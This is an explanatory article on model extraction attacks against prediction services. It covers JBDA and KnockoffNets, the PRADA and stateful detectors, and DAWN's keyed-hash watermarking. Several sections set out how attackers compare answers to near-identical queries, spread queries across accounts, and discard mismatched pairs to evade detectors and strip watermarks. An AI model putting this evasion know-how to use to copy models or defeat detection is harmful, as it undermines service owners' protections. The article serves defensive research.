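# Attackers who compare answers to similar queries, and how defenders keep their answers consistent

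## How a changed answer can reveal a defence

A prediction service is a machine-learning model that a company offers over a network. A client sends an input, such as a photograph or a question, and gets back an answer, usually for a small fee per request. The client never sees the model's design or the numbers it learned in training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell such services, and the companies behind the large chatbots sell similar access to their language models.

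An attacker can copy the behaviour of a hidden model by sending the service thousands of inputs, saving the answers, and training a new model on the pairs. This is called model extraction. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists eleven names for the copy. It uses "target model" for the original and "substitute model" for the copy, as does *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). Some attackers want to stop paying per query, while others want to study the copy to find inputs that will fool the original. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax drew over 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

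A hard label gives only the top class, such as "cat", while a soft label gives a probability for every class, such as cat 0.90, dog 0.07 and truck 0.03. Returning only hard labels gives the attacker less information per query, but it offers little protection. In *PRADA* (2018), an early study of how to detect extraction, Mika Juuti and colleagues found that switching to hard labels barely lowered the accuracy of the substitute model.

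Some defenders therefore go further and give altered answers, which they deliberately make different from the target model's own output. One reason is to spoil the substitute model, which will be a poor copy if enough of its training data is wrong, or wrong in the right places. The other reason is to mark the substitute so that the defender can recognise it later. A large neural network can memorise a few hundred arbitrary errors with little harm to its main task, so a defender can plant some errors and keep a list of the inputs, called the trigger set, with their wrong answers. The defender can later put the same inputs to a model that looks like a copy. If that model repeats the errors, it very probably learned them from the service.

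Marking requires few altered answers. The *DAWN* system (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019), which marks copies in this way, changes fewer than 0.5% of them. A marked copy can also be about as accurate as an unmarked one. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a larger model's answers under three marking schemes, and accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the 58.3% that an unmarked copy reached. However, the marks did not reliably survive the training. Spoiling also worked unevenly, with one method hurting one extraction attack but hardly affecting two others.

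### Why defenders do not simply refuse

A defender can block a client it suspects, which Juuti and colleagues call the straightforward option, but the attacker then learns that the defender has noticed. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint US advisory, describes attackers whose software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. The agencies advise providers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected extraction and, as Hsiao reported in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (2026), to do so without telling the user. An attacker who doesn't notice the change keeps collecting data that harms or marks the copied model.

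The same advisory reports that these attackers check the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures. An altered answer works as a defence only as long as attackers mistake it for a real one.

False answers can also harm honest clients, who may act on them. A client who was refused an answer would know to complain or go elsewhere. Szyller and colleagues don't try to distinguish attackers from honest clients, so everyone receives the same small share of errors.

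### The cat and the truck

Suppose an attacker sends a picture to a service and gets the answer "cat". The attacker then changes a few pixels, too few for a person to notice, and sends the picture again. This time the service returns "truck". The second query is a probe, a slightly changed version of an earlier query, sent to see whether the answer changes.

When two nearly identical images get different answers, the defender may have altered one of the answers, or the images may lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. A classifier in effect divides all possible images into regions, one for each class, and a decision boundary is the line where two regions meet. Juuti and colleagues suggest that a defender exploit this ambiguity by returning the second or third most likely class, so that the attacker believes a query has crossed a boundary when it has not.

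A disagreement between the answers to two similar images is stronger evidence of a defence when such pairs rarely disagree without one. If a defence alters 0.5% of answers and decides separately for every distinct image, the chance that it alters exactly one of the two answers is 2 × 0.005 × 0.995, or just under 1%. If only one pair in a thousand would otherwise fall on opposite sides of a class boundary, a disagreement is about eleven times as likely with the defence as without it, and the attacker has good reason to suspect a defence. But many attackers generate their queries by pushing a few genuine examples towards class boundaries (seed augmentation). If one in five of their pairs changes class naturally, the ratio falls to about 1.04, and a single disagreement is very weak evidence of a defence.

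More probes can show whether a change from "cat" to "truck" marks a real boundary or a defence. If the boundary is real, images a little further along in the same direction will usually also get "truck". If the defender altered one isolated answer, the images all around it will get "cat". Soft labels also help. The two leading classes tend to have similar probabilities near a natural boundary, so a step from cat 0.52 to truck 0.51 looks innocent, while a step from cat 0.97 to truck 0.97 looks suspicious. This is only a clue because, as *A Comprehensive Defense Framework Against Model Extraction Attacks* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out, classifiers are often overconfident about images built to fool them. The cleanest test is to send the same image twice. Unless the service has some ordinary source of randomness, two different answers reveal the defence, because no boundary can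 separate an image from itself.

Szyller and colleagues assume that the attacker has no prior expectation about any single answer and accepts it as true. This assumption favours the defender when the pictures are of cats, because a person could spot a wrong label by looking. But an attacker who checked every picture by eye would be labelling the data by hand, which is the work that extraction is supposed to save. A single wrong answer is also weak evidence of a defence. The least accurate target model in Szyller and colleagues' experiments was right only 74.4% of the time, so its ordinary mistakes would outnumber the altered answers by about fifty to one. Comparing two answers avoids both problems, because the attacker does not need to know which of them is correct.

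### What the attacker can do next

The crudest response is to discard both answers. Szyller and colleagues describe this threat to their own design, in which an attacker who gets different answers for an input and its near-copy drops the pair from the training data and so removes the mark. The attacker needs at least one extra query for every input they want to check, and also loses useful data. Jiang and colleagues argue that inputs close to a decision boundary are the most useful for training a substitute model, and these are the inputs whose pairs disagree even when the defence has changed neither answer. An attacker in the one-in-five case above would discard the most useful fifth of the data to remove the marked pairs, which make up about 1% of the total.

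An attacker who can make more queries can average over many probes instead. With hard labels, the attacker takes a majority vote. If the defence alters each answer independently 0.5% of the time, the chance that it alters three or more out of five is about one in 800,000. With soft labels, the attacker takes the mean. If the defender adds independent random noise to each answer, averaging a hundred probes reduces the noise to a tenth of its size. Both methods depend on the alterations varying from probe to probe. If all five probes get the same false answer, the majority vote will be false too.

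The attacker may also try to estimate the true answer by working backwards from the altered one. *QUEEN* (2024), which proposes a defence, writes this as a recovery function R. The attacker receives the altered probabilities ỹ and computes ŷ = R(ỹ), an estimate of the originals. Sometimes R is trivial. Several defences change the probabilities but not the top class, and an attacker can undo this by keeping only the top class, as *D-ADD* (2025) observes. Other alterations are harder to reverse because the attacker must first find which answers were altered. For instance, Jiang and colleagues' defence swaps the highest probability with the lowest, turning cat 0.90, dog 0.07, truck 0.03 into truck 0.90, dog 0.07, cat 0.03. An attacker who knows about the swap can easily reverse it, but doing so for every answer would corrupt the unaltered ones.

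Attackers can also combine repeated queries with estimation. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attack by Yan and colleagues on a defence that added noise to answers near the decision boundary. The attackers sent duplicate queries, set up equations from the differing answers, and solved them to approximate the true output. Oliynyk and colleagues also write in their survey that DynaMarks, a marking scheme, resists repeated queries because its changes are random. This is hard to reconcile with Yan and colleagues' attack, which relied on random changes to the answers.

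Lastly, the attacker can ask again from another account. This works against any defence that alters answers only for suspected attackers. If a flagged account gets "truck" and a fresh one gets "cat", the attacker learns that the true answer is "cat" and that the first account is under suspicion. Attackers can use many accounts, and the figures that Anthropic published come to fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average. Juuti and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough accounts can get round their detector altogether, since it examines each client separately.

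### Four kinds of consistency

Each of these responses exploits an inconsistency in the answers, but not always the same one. A defence can be secure in one respect and still vulnerable in another, so it helps to distinguish four properties.

- Consistency for exact repeats: the same input gets the same answer every time. Szyller and colleagues assume that any attacker expects this much.
- Consistency for similar inputs: a picture and its near-copy get the same treatment, so that the defender alters both answers in the same way or leaves both alone.
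- Consistency across accounts: the answer does not depend on who asks.
- Consistency over time: the answer next week is the answer today.

A rule that decides from a secret key and the exact input can provide all of these except consistency for similar inputs, because changing one pixel produces a fresh decision. A defence that starts altering answers only after an alarm has trouble staying consistent over time. In Juuti and colleagues' tests on a model that reads handwritten digits, the alarm came after 120 to 140 queries for two attacks and after 5,560 for a third. Every answer before the alarm was true. An attacker who later repeats an early query can therefore compare a true answer with an altered one, unless the defender has kept a record of its first answer.

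The target model itself gives different answers to similar inputs on either side of a boundary, so the defender's altered answers can sometimes disagree with their neighbours. They should do so no more often, and in no stranger a pattern, than the model's own answers do. Juuti and colleagues tested their detector on sequences of 30 photographs of a single road sign, taken from a shrinking distance, to imitate an honest client with a camera in a moving car. That client, like an attacker, would notice if the sign's label changed for one frame.

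### What the attacker knows and what a query costs

In nearly all this research, the attacker has black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and see the answers but nothing else. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the attacker has little genuine data. Two of the three attacks they test start from 100 or 1,000 real images, depending on the task, and can make up to roughly 10,000 or 100,000 queries.

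Researchers differ far more on what the attacker knows about the defence. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the secret keys, marking rules or detection thresholds, while Juuti and colleagues assume the attacker knows the whole detection method, including the threshold. Assuming the attacker knows the method is safer when judging a defence that depends on going unnoticed, because an adaptive attacker, who knows or guesses how the defence works and changes the attack to suit, would probe for it. Oliynyk and colleagues found in 2023 that few studies of extraction had considered such attackers. Liu and colleagues test two adaptive attacks, but both rewrite the answers after collecting them and leave the queries unchanged, so neither compares answers to similar inputs.

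The cost of queries seldom stops an attacker, at least for small models. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018), Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed $0.09 worth of queries at Amazon's prices to copy most simple linear classifiers. When the service randomised its answers, the cost rose fortyfold, but only to $3.65.

Extra queries matter mainly because they attract attention. To evade Juuti and colleagues' detector, an attacker had to add three to ten dummy queries for every useful one, which the researchers regard as a lower bound. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) similarly reports that hiding among innocuous queries raises an attacker's overhead by a factor of 4 to 6.67. Probes add to this overhead, and they are conspicuous because detectors based on the distance between queries are built to find a stream of near-identical pictures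 from one client.

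## How attackers turn a few examples into many similar queries

An attacker who wants to copy a model needs thousands of labelled inputs but often has only a handful. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried picking inputs with Gaussian noise, but their substitute models failed to learn from the target model's answers, probably because noise looks nothing like real inputs. They instead started from a few real examples and changed each one slightly, in a direction computed from the partly trained substitute. They named this method Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, which later papers shorten to JBDA. They wanted a substitute mainly to find inputs that fool the target model, but later researchers also used the method to copy models.

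### Growing a seed set

For a service that reads handwritten digits, the attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker collects a seed set, for example ten images of each digit. Papernot and colleagues drew one such set of 100 themselves with a laptop trackpad.
2. The attacker sends each image to the service and records the label.
3. The attacker trains a substitute model on the labelled images.
4. For each image, the attacker works out how every pixel affects the substitute's score for the recorded label, and shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount accordingly. This gives one new image for each old one.
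5. The attacker sends the new images to the service, adds them to the set with their labels, and returns to step 3.

In symbols, step 4 is

S₍ρ+1₎ = { x + λ · sgn( J_F(x)[Õ(x)] ) : x ∈ S₍ρ₎ } ∪ S₍ρ₎

Here S₍ρ₎ is the set of images after ρ rounds, x is one image in it, and Õ(x) is the label the service gave x. F is the substitute, and J_F(x) is its Jacobian matrix at x, a table of how fast each class score changes as each pixel changes. The square brackets pick out the row for the label Õ(x). The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves up or down by the same step λ. Papernot and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.1, with pixels running from 0 to 1. The final "∪ S₍ρ₎" keeps the old images in the set. The attacker can compute all of this without querying the service again, because the substitute is the attacker's own model.

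Papers differ on the direction of the step. In Papernot and colleagues' formula, the step raises the substitute's score for the current label, which moves the image deeper into its class. They also found that reversing the step every few rounds improved the copy. Juuti and colleagues, who tested JBDA in *PRADA*, describe a step along the gradient of the substitute's error, which lowers the score for the current label and pushes the image towards a class boundary. Stepping towards the boundary produces more pairs of similar images whose labels naturally differ.

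Each round adds one new image for every existing one, so n seeds become n × 2^ρ images after ρ rounds. A hundred seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds, the figure Papernot and colleagues report. Eight rounds would give 25,600 and ten 102,400. These are also the total numbers of queries, since the service needs to label each image only once. Juuti and colleagues ran ten rounds on digits. For traffic signs they started with 430 seeds, which become 110,080 images after eight rounds. Their paper prints 110,800 in one place and 110,880 in another, presumably by mistake.

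In the six-round attack, the substitute that started from the trackpad digits improved from 18.7% accuracy to 67.0%. The one that started from 150 standard test images reached 81.2%. Neither substitute classified digits well, but both had learned enough about the target's class boundaries to be useful in an attack. Papernot and colleagues used the better one to alter digits, and the target model, hosted by a company called MetaMind, misclassified 84% of them.

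Doubling the set every round soon requires a lot of queries, so Papernot and colleagues also tried doubling it for three rounds and then extending only 400 randomly chosen images in each later round. Ten rounds then take 100 × 2³ + 400 × 7 = 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. Combined with the reversing step, this version agreed with a neural-network target on 82.9% of test images, compared with 78.0% for plain JBDA.

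Under plain doubling, each seed grows into a family of 64 after six rounds, and each of the 63 descendants is one step away from its parent. For a digit of 28 × 28 pixels, one step is a straight-line (Euclidean) distance of at most 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, and a person would see the same digit with some grey speckle. Family members several steps apart can look less alike, since a pixel that moved the same way in all six rounds has changed by 0.6. But 6,300 of the 6,400 queries are within one step of an earlier query.

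### Random targets

An attacker wastes queries by making them too similar, because a point that overlaps earlier ones adds almost no information. Juuti and colleagues showed this with a small network trained on points in a plane, divided into three classes. Over six rounds of JBDA, the new points began to overlap after the first round. Each step moved a point greedily toward the nearest other class, so if the substitute model had barely changed since the last round, the step led to much the same place.

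Their remedy was to choose a class at random and move the image towards that. They called the variant T-RND, and later papers call it JBDA-TR. It takes several small steps, each of the form

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵗ⁾ − ε · sgn( ∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y_r) )

where x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the image after t small steps, ε is the size of a small step, y_r is the randomly chosen class, and L is the substitute's error if y_r were the right answer. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which that error grows, so the minus sign makes the image look more like class y_r to the substitute. In the version that Jiang and colleagues describe, the attacker picks a new y_r at every small step.

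One image can now produce several new images, each aimed at a different class. Juuti and colleagues let the set grow fourfold per round, so 100 seeds become 102,400 images in five rounds, where doubling would take ten. Jiang and colleagues seem to have only doubled their set each round. They ran six rounds from 100 seeds with a budget of about 10,000 queries, which is enough for doubling (6,400) but not for quadrupling (409,600).

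Juuti and colleagues improved on JBDA by changing both the queries and how the substitute was trained. With about 100,000 queries, the two changes together raised agreement between the substitute and the target model from 95.1% to 97.9% on digits and from 16.9% to 47.6% on traffic signs. When both methods used the same training, random targets with small steps added only 0.7 percentage points on digits and 11.2 on traffic signs.

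A much cruder method, which shifts each colour channel of an image by a random amount and uses no substitute to choose the direction, did even better on the signs. It reached 62.5% agreement, perhaps because the seeds and the target's training images differed a lot in contrast. On digits, where it can only change brightness, it did about seven points worse than JBDA. An attacker can therefore produce families of similar queries with ordinary image editing.

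### Fresh images and natural photographs

In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) attacked commercial services with far fewer queries. Their attacker builds a substitute from a network that someone else has trained on a large image collection, retraining only the last few layers. In each round, the attacker slightly changes each image in a new batch so that the substitute's internal representation of it resembles that of an image from another class, then sends only the changed versions to the service. Against a traffic-sign model that the researchers had trained on Microsoft's service, 2,150 queries costing $2.15 produced a substitute with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for the target. Unaltered images did nearly as well, at 70.0% for the same number of queries, so much of the reduction in queries came from using a pretrained network. The alterations mattered more with 1,290 queries,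 when accuracy was 66.9% with them and 45.3% without.

Cloudleak's designers describe it as using new images in every round, so a query need not closely resemble any other. But an attacker with few images has to use each one many times, so some of the queries will be similar. Jiang and colleagues, for example, allow Cloudleak only about one seed image for every 100 queries.

Ordinary augmentation, such as cropping or rotating, produces queries that are similar in content rather than in pixels. To copy a service that reads emotions from faces, Yu and colleagues cut random patches from a set of 4,900 portraits, then rotated some by 90 degrees and turned some grey. Two patches from one portrait show the same face but would look unrelated in a pixel-by-pixel comparison, so a defender who measures similarity that way can miss the pair.

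KnockoffNets, another widely used attack, needs no seeds. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the attacker samples photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and trains a substitute on the probabilities the service returns for them. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's training data or design, or even what its classes mean. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that the attack worked well even when the substitute had a different architecture, as long as both networks had been pre-trained. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that KnockoffNets needs thousands of queries, while attacks that create their inputs with a generative model need millions. The attack is still used as a benchmark, and is one of two in *Model Stealing Through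 the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

The settings Jiang and colleagues used show how differently the two approaches obtain their queries. MNIST contains handwritten digits, FashionMNIST contains clothing pictures in the same format, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs, and ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet.

| Target model trained on | Seeds for JBDA-TR and Cloudleak | Their query budget (approx.) | Source of KnockoffNets images | KnockoffNets queries |
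|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10,000 | FashionMNIST | 60,000 |
| FashionMNIST | 100 | 10,000 | MNIST | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | CIFAR-100 | 50,000 |
| ImageNette | 1,000 | 100,000 | ImageNet | 13,000 |

KnockoffNets sends each natural image once. Two photographs of dogs may look somewhat alike, but neither is an edited copy of the other, so a service has no particular reason to give them the same answer.

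### What the attacker gets for free

An attacker who uses JBDA can run thousands of consistency checks without sending extra queries. The 6,400 queries in the six-round example contain 6,300 pairs of parent and child images whose labels the attacker can compare. If a defence alters 0.5% of answers and decides separately for each image, about 63 of these pairs will have exactly one altered answer. An attacker who uses KnockoffNets gets no such pairs and would have to send a separate probe for each answer they wanted to check.

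The checks that need no extra queries are hard to interpret, though. If one pair in five changes class naturally, the attacker will see about 1,260 ordinary disagreements alongside the 63 suspicious ones. Comparing an image with the rest of its family helps a little, but half of the images come from the last round and have no children yet, so the attacker has less to compare them with.

In plain JBDA, an altered answer also affects later queries. The formula uses the service's label to choose a row of the Jacobian, so a false label moves the next image in the wrong direction. With random targets, the label no longer chooses the row, and a false label harms the attack only through the substitute's training.

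### PRADA and the shape of the distances

The defender sees the same pairs of similar queries. Jiang and colleagues use the similarity to recognise queries related to one that their defence has already answered falsely, while Juuti and colleagues' detector, PRADA, uses it to identify the attack itself.

For each client, PRADA keeps a list of distances. When a new image arrives, PRADA measures its distance to the nearest earlier image that received the same label and adds this to the list. To save memory, it leaves out of this comparison earlier images that lay unusually close to their neighbours. Juuti and colleagues expect an honest client's distances to form roughly a bell curve, as distances between random points in a box do. In a JBDA attack, the step size controls the distances, so many are nearly equal and the curve has a spike.

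Once the list has more than 100 entries, PRADA removes extreme values and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a standard measure of how closely numbers follow a bell curve:

W = ( Σ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎ )² / Σ ( dᵢ − d̄ )²

The d₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in ascending order, d̄ is their mean, and the aᵢ are constants that depend on how a sorted sample from a bell curve would look. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve well. If W falls below a threshold δ, PRADA raises an alarm.

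On digits, PRADA detected JBDA 20 queries after the attacker had used up the 100 genuine seeds. On traffic signs, it detected the attack at 430 queries, just as the seeds ran out. PRADA missed JBDA-TR on the signs completely at δ = 0.87, the highest threshold that gave no false alarms, because the attack's larger steps happened to match the natural spread of distances between sign photographs. With δ raised to 0.94, PRADA caught it after 440 queries. But this threshold caused many false alarms for the simulated car approaching a road sign, which also sends groups of similar images, and Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not suit every service.

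The results for Cloudleak also depend on the threshold. Yu and colleagues write that their attack can easily evade PRADA, and on traffic signs with δ = 0.92, PRADA missed four of the six versions they tried. With δ = 0.97, it caught all six after 110 queries. However, the highest threshold they found without false alarms was 0.91, so the stricter setting might well have flagged honest clients. PRADA can catch an attack like this even if no two queries are near-copies, because it tests the whole distribution of distances between queries, not just whether some are close. *D-ADD* plots these distances for natural images from the wrong dataset, such as clothing images sent to a digit classifier, and concludes that PRADA is too insensitive to detect KnockoffNets or attacks that generate their data from scratch.

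Spreading queries over several accounts weakens PRADA for two reasons. PRADA never measures the distance between a parent and its child if they arrive from different accounts. Each account also sends fewer queries, so the test has less data and starts later or not at all. The defender could pool all clients' records, but would then have to compare each query with many more images, and unrelated customers sometimes send the same picture.

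### Counting near neighbours

A more direct approach is to look for queries that are suspiciously close to earlier ones. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presents a detector that does this. It is "stateful" because it remembers past queries instead of judging each one alone. It was designed to catch people who send thousands of variations on one picture to find an adversarial example, an image with a small change that makes the target model misclassify it.

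The detector turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, using a neural network trained to give similar lists to images that look alike to a person. It then computes the image's average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account. If the average is below a threshold, the service treats the query as part of an attack and can close the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger the detector.

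Against two standard attacks on a CIFAR-10 model, the detector raised an average of 6,377 alarms in 325,200 queries for one and 288 alarms in 14,720 queries for the other. Both rates are one alarm for every 51 queries. The detector clears its record after each alarm and needs 50 stored queries before it can raise another, so it was raising alarms about as often as its design allows.

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who disguise each query before sending it. The most effective disguise reduced the average to 97 alarms per successful attack, so the attacker would still lose 97 accounts. When the researchers replaced the trained network with plain pixel distance, the same attack set off only 12 alarms. They criticize PRADA for the same weakness, since it also measures distance in pixels.

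Chen and colleagues did not test the detector on model extraction, and it would be less suited to the query families that JBDA grows. In a family of 64, only the last 14 queries have 50 or more earlier relatives. For the other 78%, the detector's average would have to include unrelated images. A defender could average over fewer neighbours, but they found that this requires a lower distance threshold to keep false alarms at 0.1%, which lets attackers send queries that are closer together without being detected. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch for a given rate of false alarms.

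Closing an attacker's account can also reveal how the detector works. An attacker who notes which query caused the closure learns that it was similar enough to earlier queries to trigger the detector. Chen and colleagues estimate that each closed account reveals only a few bits of information, and suggest waiting before closing it to reduce this further.

Newer detectors still rely on similarity. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests one against OARS, an attack designed to evade stateful defences, and reports that OARS succeeded only by adding a large amount of noise, which defeats the purpose of an adversarial example. This is less reassuring about extraction, because queries used only to train a copy don't have to look natural. Noise still limits the attacker, though, since a copy learns little from images that no longer resemble real inputs.

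## DAWN: watermarking a small share of answers with a secret key

DAWN (Dynamic Adversarial Watermarking of Neural Networks) assumes that someone will manage to copy the target model, and it does not try to detect attackers. Szyller and colleagues released the design in 2019 and published it at the ACM Multimedia conference in 2021. A copy trained on the target model's answers learns a small set of planted errors, which serve as the watermark. Earlier schemes put the watermark into the target model during its training, which doesn't help here because the attacker trains the substitute. DAWN leaves the target model unchanged and alters only the answers before they reach the client.

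### How DAWN chooses and alters an answer

DAWN uses a keyed hash, a function that combines an input with a secret key to produce a string of bits. The same input and key always give the same string. Without the key, nobody can predict the string, and changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different one. DAWN's hash, HMAC with SHA-256, produces 256 bits. The first half determines whether DAWN alters the answer, and the second half determines how.

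For the first step, DAWN reads 128 bits as a whole number between 0 and 2¹²⁸ − 1 and checks whether it falls below a threshold:

W(x) = 1 if HMAC(K, x)[first 128 bits] < r · 2¹²⁸, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the input, K is the secret key and r is the share of answers the defender wants to alter. Since the hash behaves like a random number, it falls below the threshold for a fraction r of all inputs. With r = 0.005, DAWN alters about one answer in 200.

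If W(x) = 1, DAWN uses the other 128 bits as the key for a shuffle of the class probabilities. An answer of cat 0.90, dog 0.07, truck 0.03 might become truck 0.90, cat 0.07, dog 0.03. The numbers stay the same, so the false answer has the same confidence as the true one, and an attacker can't detect it by looking for oddly low or uneven probabilities. A plain random shuffle of ten classes leaves the highest probability in place one time in ten, so about a tenth of the chosen answers still have the correct top class unless the shuffle rules this out.

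The service can apply this rule without a record of past queries, but the defender has to save the queries whose answers it changed, because they make up the trigger set.

### How the defender recognises a copy

An unrelated model could repeat some of the altered answers in the trigger set by luck. If each of its answers is a random guess among m classes, the chance that it disagrees with at most a share e of the trigger set T is

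P = Σ C(|T|, i) · ((m − 1)/m)ⁱ · (1/m)^(|T| − i), summed over i from 0 to ⌊e·|T|⌋

where |T| is the number of inputs in the trigger set, i is the number of disagreements, and C(|T|, i) is the number of ways to choose which i inputs they fall on.

In one experiment, an attacker sent 25,600 queries (100 seeds doubled eight times) to MNIST-5L, a five-layer network for handwritten digits, and DAWN altered 109 of the answers, or 0.426%. Suppose the defender accepts a model as a copy if it disagrees on no more than half of the trigger set. An unrelated model would then have to match at least 55 of the 109 altered answers to be mistaken for a copy, with a one-in-ten chance of matching each. The formula gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, far below the maximum chance of error that Szyller and colleagues promise, 2⁻⁶⁴ or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. They report that DAWN marked every substitute model in their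 tests and reduced the service's accuracy by between 0.03% and 0.5%.

An accurate unrelated model rarely matches an altered answer, even though it doesn't guess at random, because it usually gives the true class, which altered answers rarely contain. With a plain shuffle, it would match about one time in ten, about as often as a random guess.

The evidence is weaker against an attacker who needs few queries. The Cloudleak attack on a traffic-sign model took 2,150 queries, and at the same rate DAWN would alter only about nine of the answers. For a model with ten classes, an unrelated model would match at least five of those nine by chance about once in 1,100 tries. A defender who expects such attacks has to alter a larger share of everyone's answers.

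The trigger set also has to predate the dispute. Otherwise a dishonest company could search for inputs that a rival's model gets wrong and present them as its own watermark. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the trigger set in advance would prevent this, and revealing the key to a judge would show that the altered answers follow from the key.

### Changing one pixel

Changing one pixel changes the hash, so Szyller and colleagues warn that an attacker can remove the watermark by discarding every pair of near-copies whose answers differ.

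In the MNIST-5L experiment, the attacker would need 25,600 extra queries, one for each original, doubling the total. An altered answer would survive only if DAWN altered both members of a pair. At a rate of 0.426%, the expected number of such pairs is 25,600 × 0.00426², or about 0.5. Even then, the two false answers would usually be different classes. The attacker would therefore almost certainly remove the whole watermark, but would also lose some useful images near class boundaries.

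### Hashing a summary of the image

Szyller and colleagues' remedy is to hash a rough summary of the input, which small changes should leave intact. They call the function that produces the summary a mapping function, and build it from a middle layer of the target model:

1. The defender runs a collection of ordinary images through the target model and records the values, or features, that the middle layer produces.
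2. For each feature, the defender finds the median over all the images.
3. When a query arrives, the service compares each feature with its median and writes 1 if it is higher and 0 if it is not.
4. DAWN hashes the resulting string of zeros and ones in place of the raw image.

Suppose the layer has four features with medians 0.8, 1.1, 0.3 and 2.0. An image that produces 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.3 gets the string 1011. A near-copy that produces 1.19, 0.42, 0.88 and 2.31 also gets 1011, so the hash, the decision and the shuffle are the same. But if the last feature had been 2.01, a tiny change could lower it to 1.99, which would change the string to 1010 and give a completely different hash.

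The middle layer is a compromise between the pixels, which change too easily to serve as a summary, and the final layer, where nearly all pictures the model confidently labels as cats look the same. If DAWN used the final layer, it would have to alter its answers for all of those pictures or none of them. Using the median splits the images into two equal halves on each feature, which keeps the number of different strings as high as possible for a given number of features.

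Unlike the raw image, the summary also depends on the target model. If the defender retrains the model, the features and medians change, and DAWN makes a new decision about every input. An attacker who repeats old queries after the update could compare the two sets of answers. The defender can avoid this by keeping the old network to compute the summaries, but must then run two networks for every query.

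### How often the summary survives a probe

Szyller and colleagues tested the mapping function on 10,000 MNIST digits, 121 of which DAWN had selected for altered answers. They made ten perturbed versions of each image and checked whether these kept the original's mapping value and prediction. For the 121 selected images, both stayed the same in about 93% of cases with the smallest perturbations and about 74% with the largest.

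The result for the selected images matters much more than the result for all 10,000. When an ordinary image's mapping value changes, DAWN decides afresh whether to alter the answer. More than 98 times in 100 it leaves the answer alone again, and the attacker sees nothing unusual. When a selected image's mapping value changes, the probe almost always gets a true answer, which exposes the original answer as false.

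The percentages seem to apply to single probes, but the attacker can send several. The table shows how many of the 109 altered answers in the MNIST-5L experiment would remain if the attacker discarded every image for which any probe disagreed, assuming that each probe succeeds or fails independently.

| Probes per image | Survivors if 93% of probes agree | Survivors if 74% of probes agree |
|---|---|---|
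| 1 | 101 | 81 |
| 3 | 88 | 44 |
| 10 | 53 | 5 |

If the attacker made a single probe, the substitute would still learn at least 81 of the 109 errors, well above the 55 that the defender needs. The attacker would need three probes to defeat the test with the larger perturbations, or about ten with the smaller ones, since 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.48.

However, the assumption of independence favours the attacker. An image with a feature right next to its median will fail many probes, while one whose features are all far from their medians may pass every time. At the extreme, if the same images always failed and the rest never did, 101 or 81 altered answers would survive any number of probes. The real numbers are between these figures and the ones in the table. Szyller and colleagues could have settled this by reporting how many of the 121 images passed all ten probes.

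Ten probes per image would also raise the attacker's total from 25,600 queries to 281,600. A majority vote would not help, because most probes return the same false answer as the original, so the attacker has to discard any image whose answers disagree.

The 121 selected images kept their mapping value and prediction less often than the dataset as a whole. Szyller and colleagues give no reason, and the design doesn't suggest one, since a keyed hash doesn't favor fragile images, meaning those whose mapping value or prediction changes easily. Chance could explain a small gap, because the average for a random sample of 121 images could easily be off by one to three percentage points. Grouping could make the gap larger. All images with the same mapping value enter the trigger set together, so the 121 may come from far fewer groups, and one fragile group could lower the average.

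The experiment also covers only small changes to simple images. Digits are among the easiest images for a network to classify, and features computed from colour photographs may be less stable. An attacker who knows about the mapping function would choose larger changes, as long as the picture still showed the same thing.

### What happens when the errors come in groups

In all their other experiments, Szyller and colleagues used the identity as the mapping function, so DAWN hashed the raw image. The 109 altered answers and the successful marking of every substitute therefore come from the version of DAWN that a one-pixel probe defeats. A mapping function that groups similar images would change both DAWN's resistance to probes and the pattern of false answers, because similar images would get them together.

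This matters most for attacks that start from a few seeds. In the MNIST-5L experiment, each of 100 seeds would have a family of 256 images. If the mapping function worked perfectly and gave every member of a family the same value, DAWN would make only 100 separate decisions, each with a 0.426% chance of altering the answers. The chance that it altered nothing would be 0.99574¹⁰⁰, or about 65%. In practice, images drift apart over eight rounds and a family would split into several groups, so that chance would be smaller. But the better the mapping function works, the more likely an attacker is to get an unmarked copy by luck, without trying to avoid the watermark.

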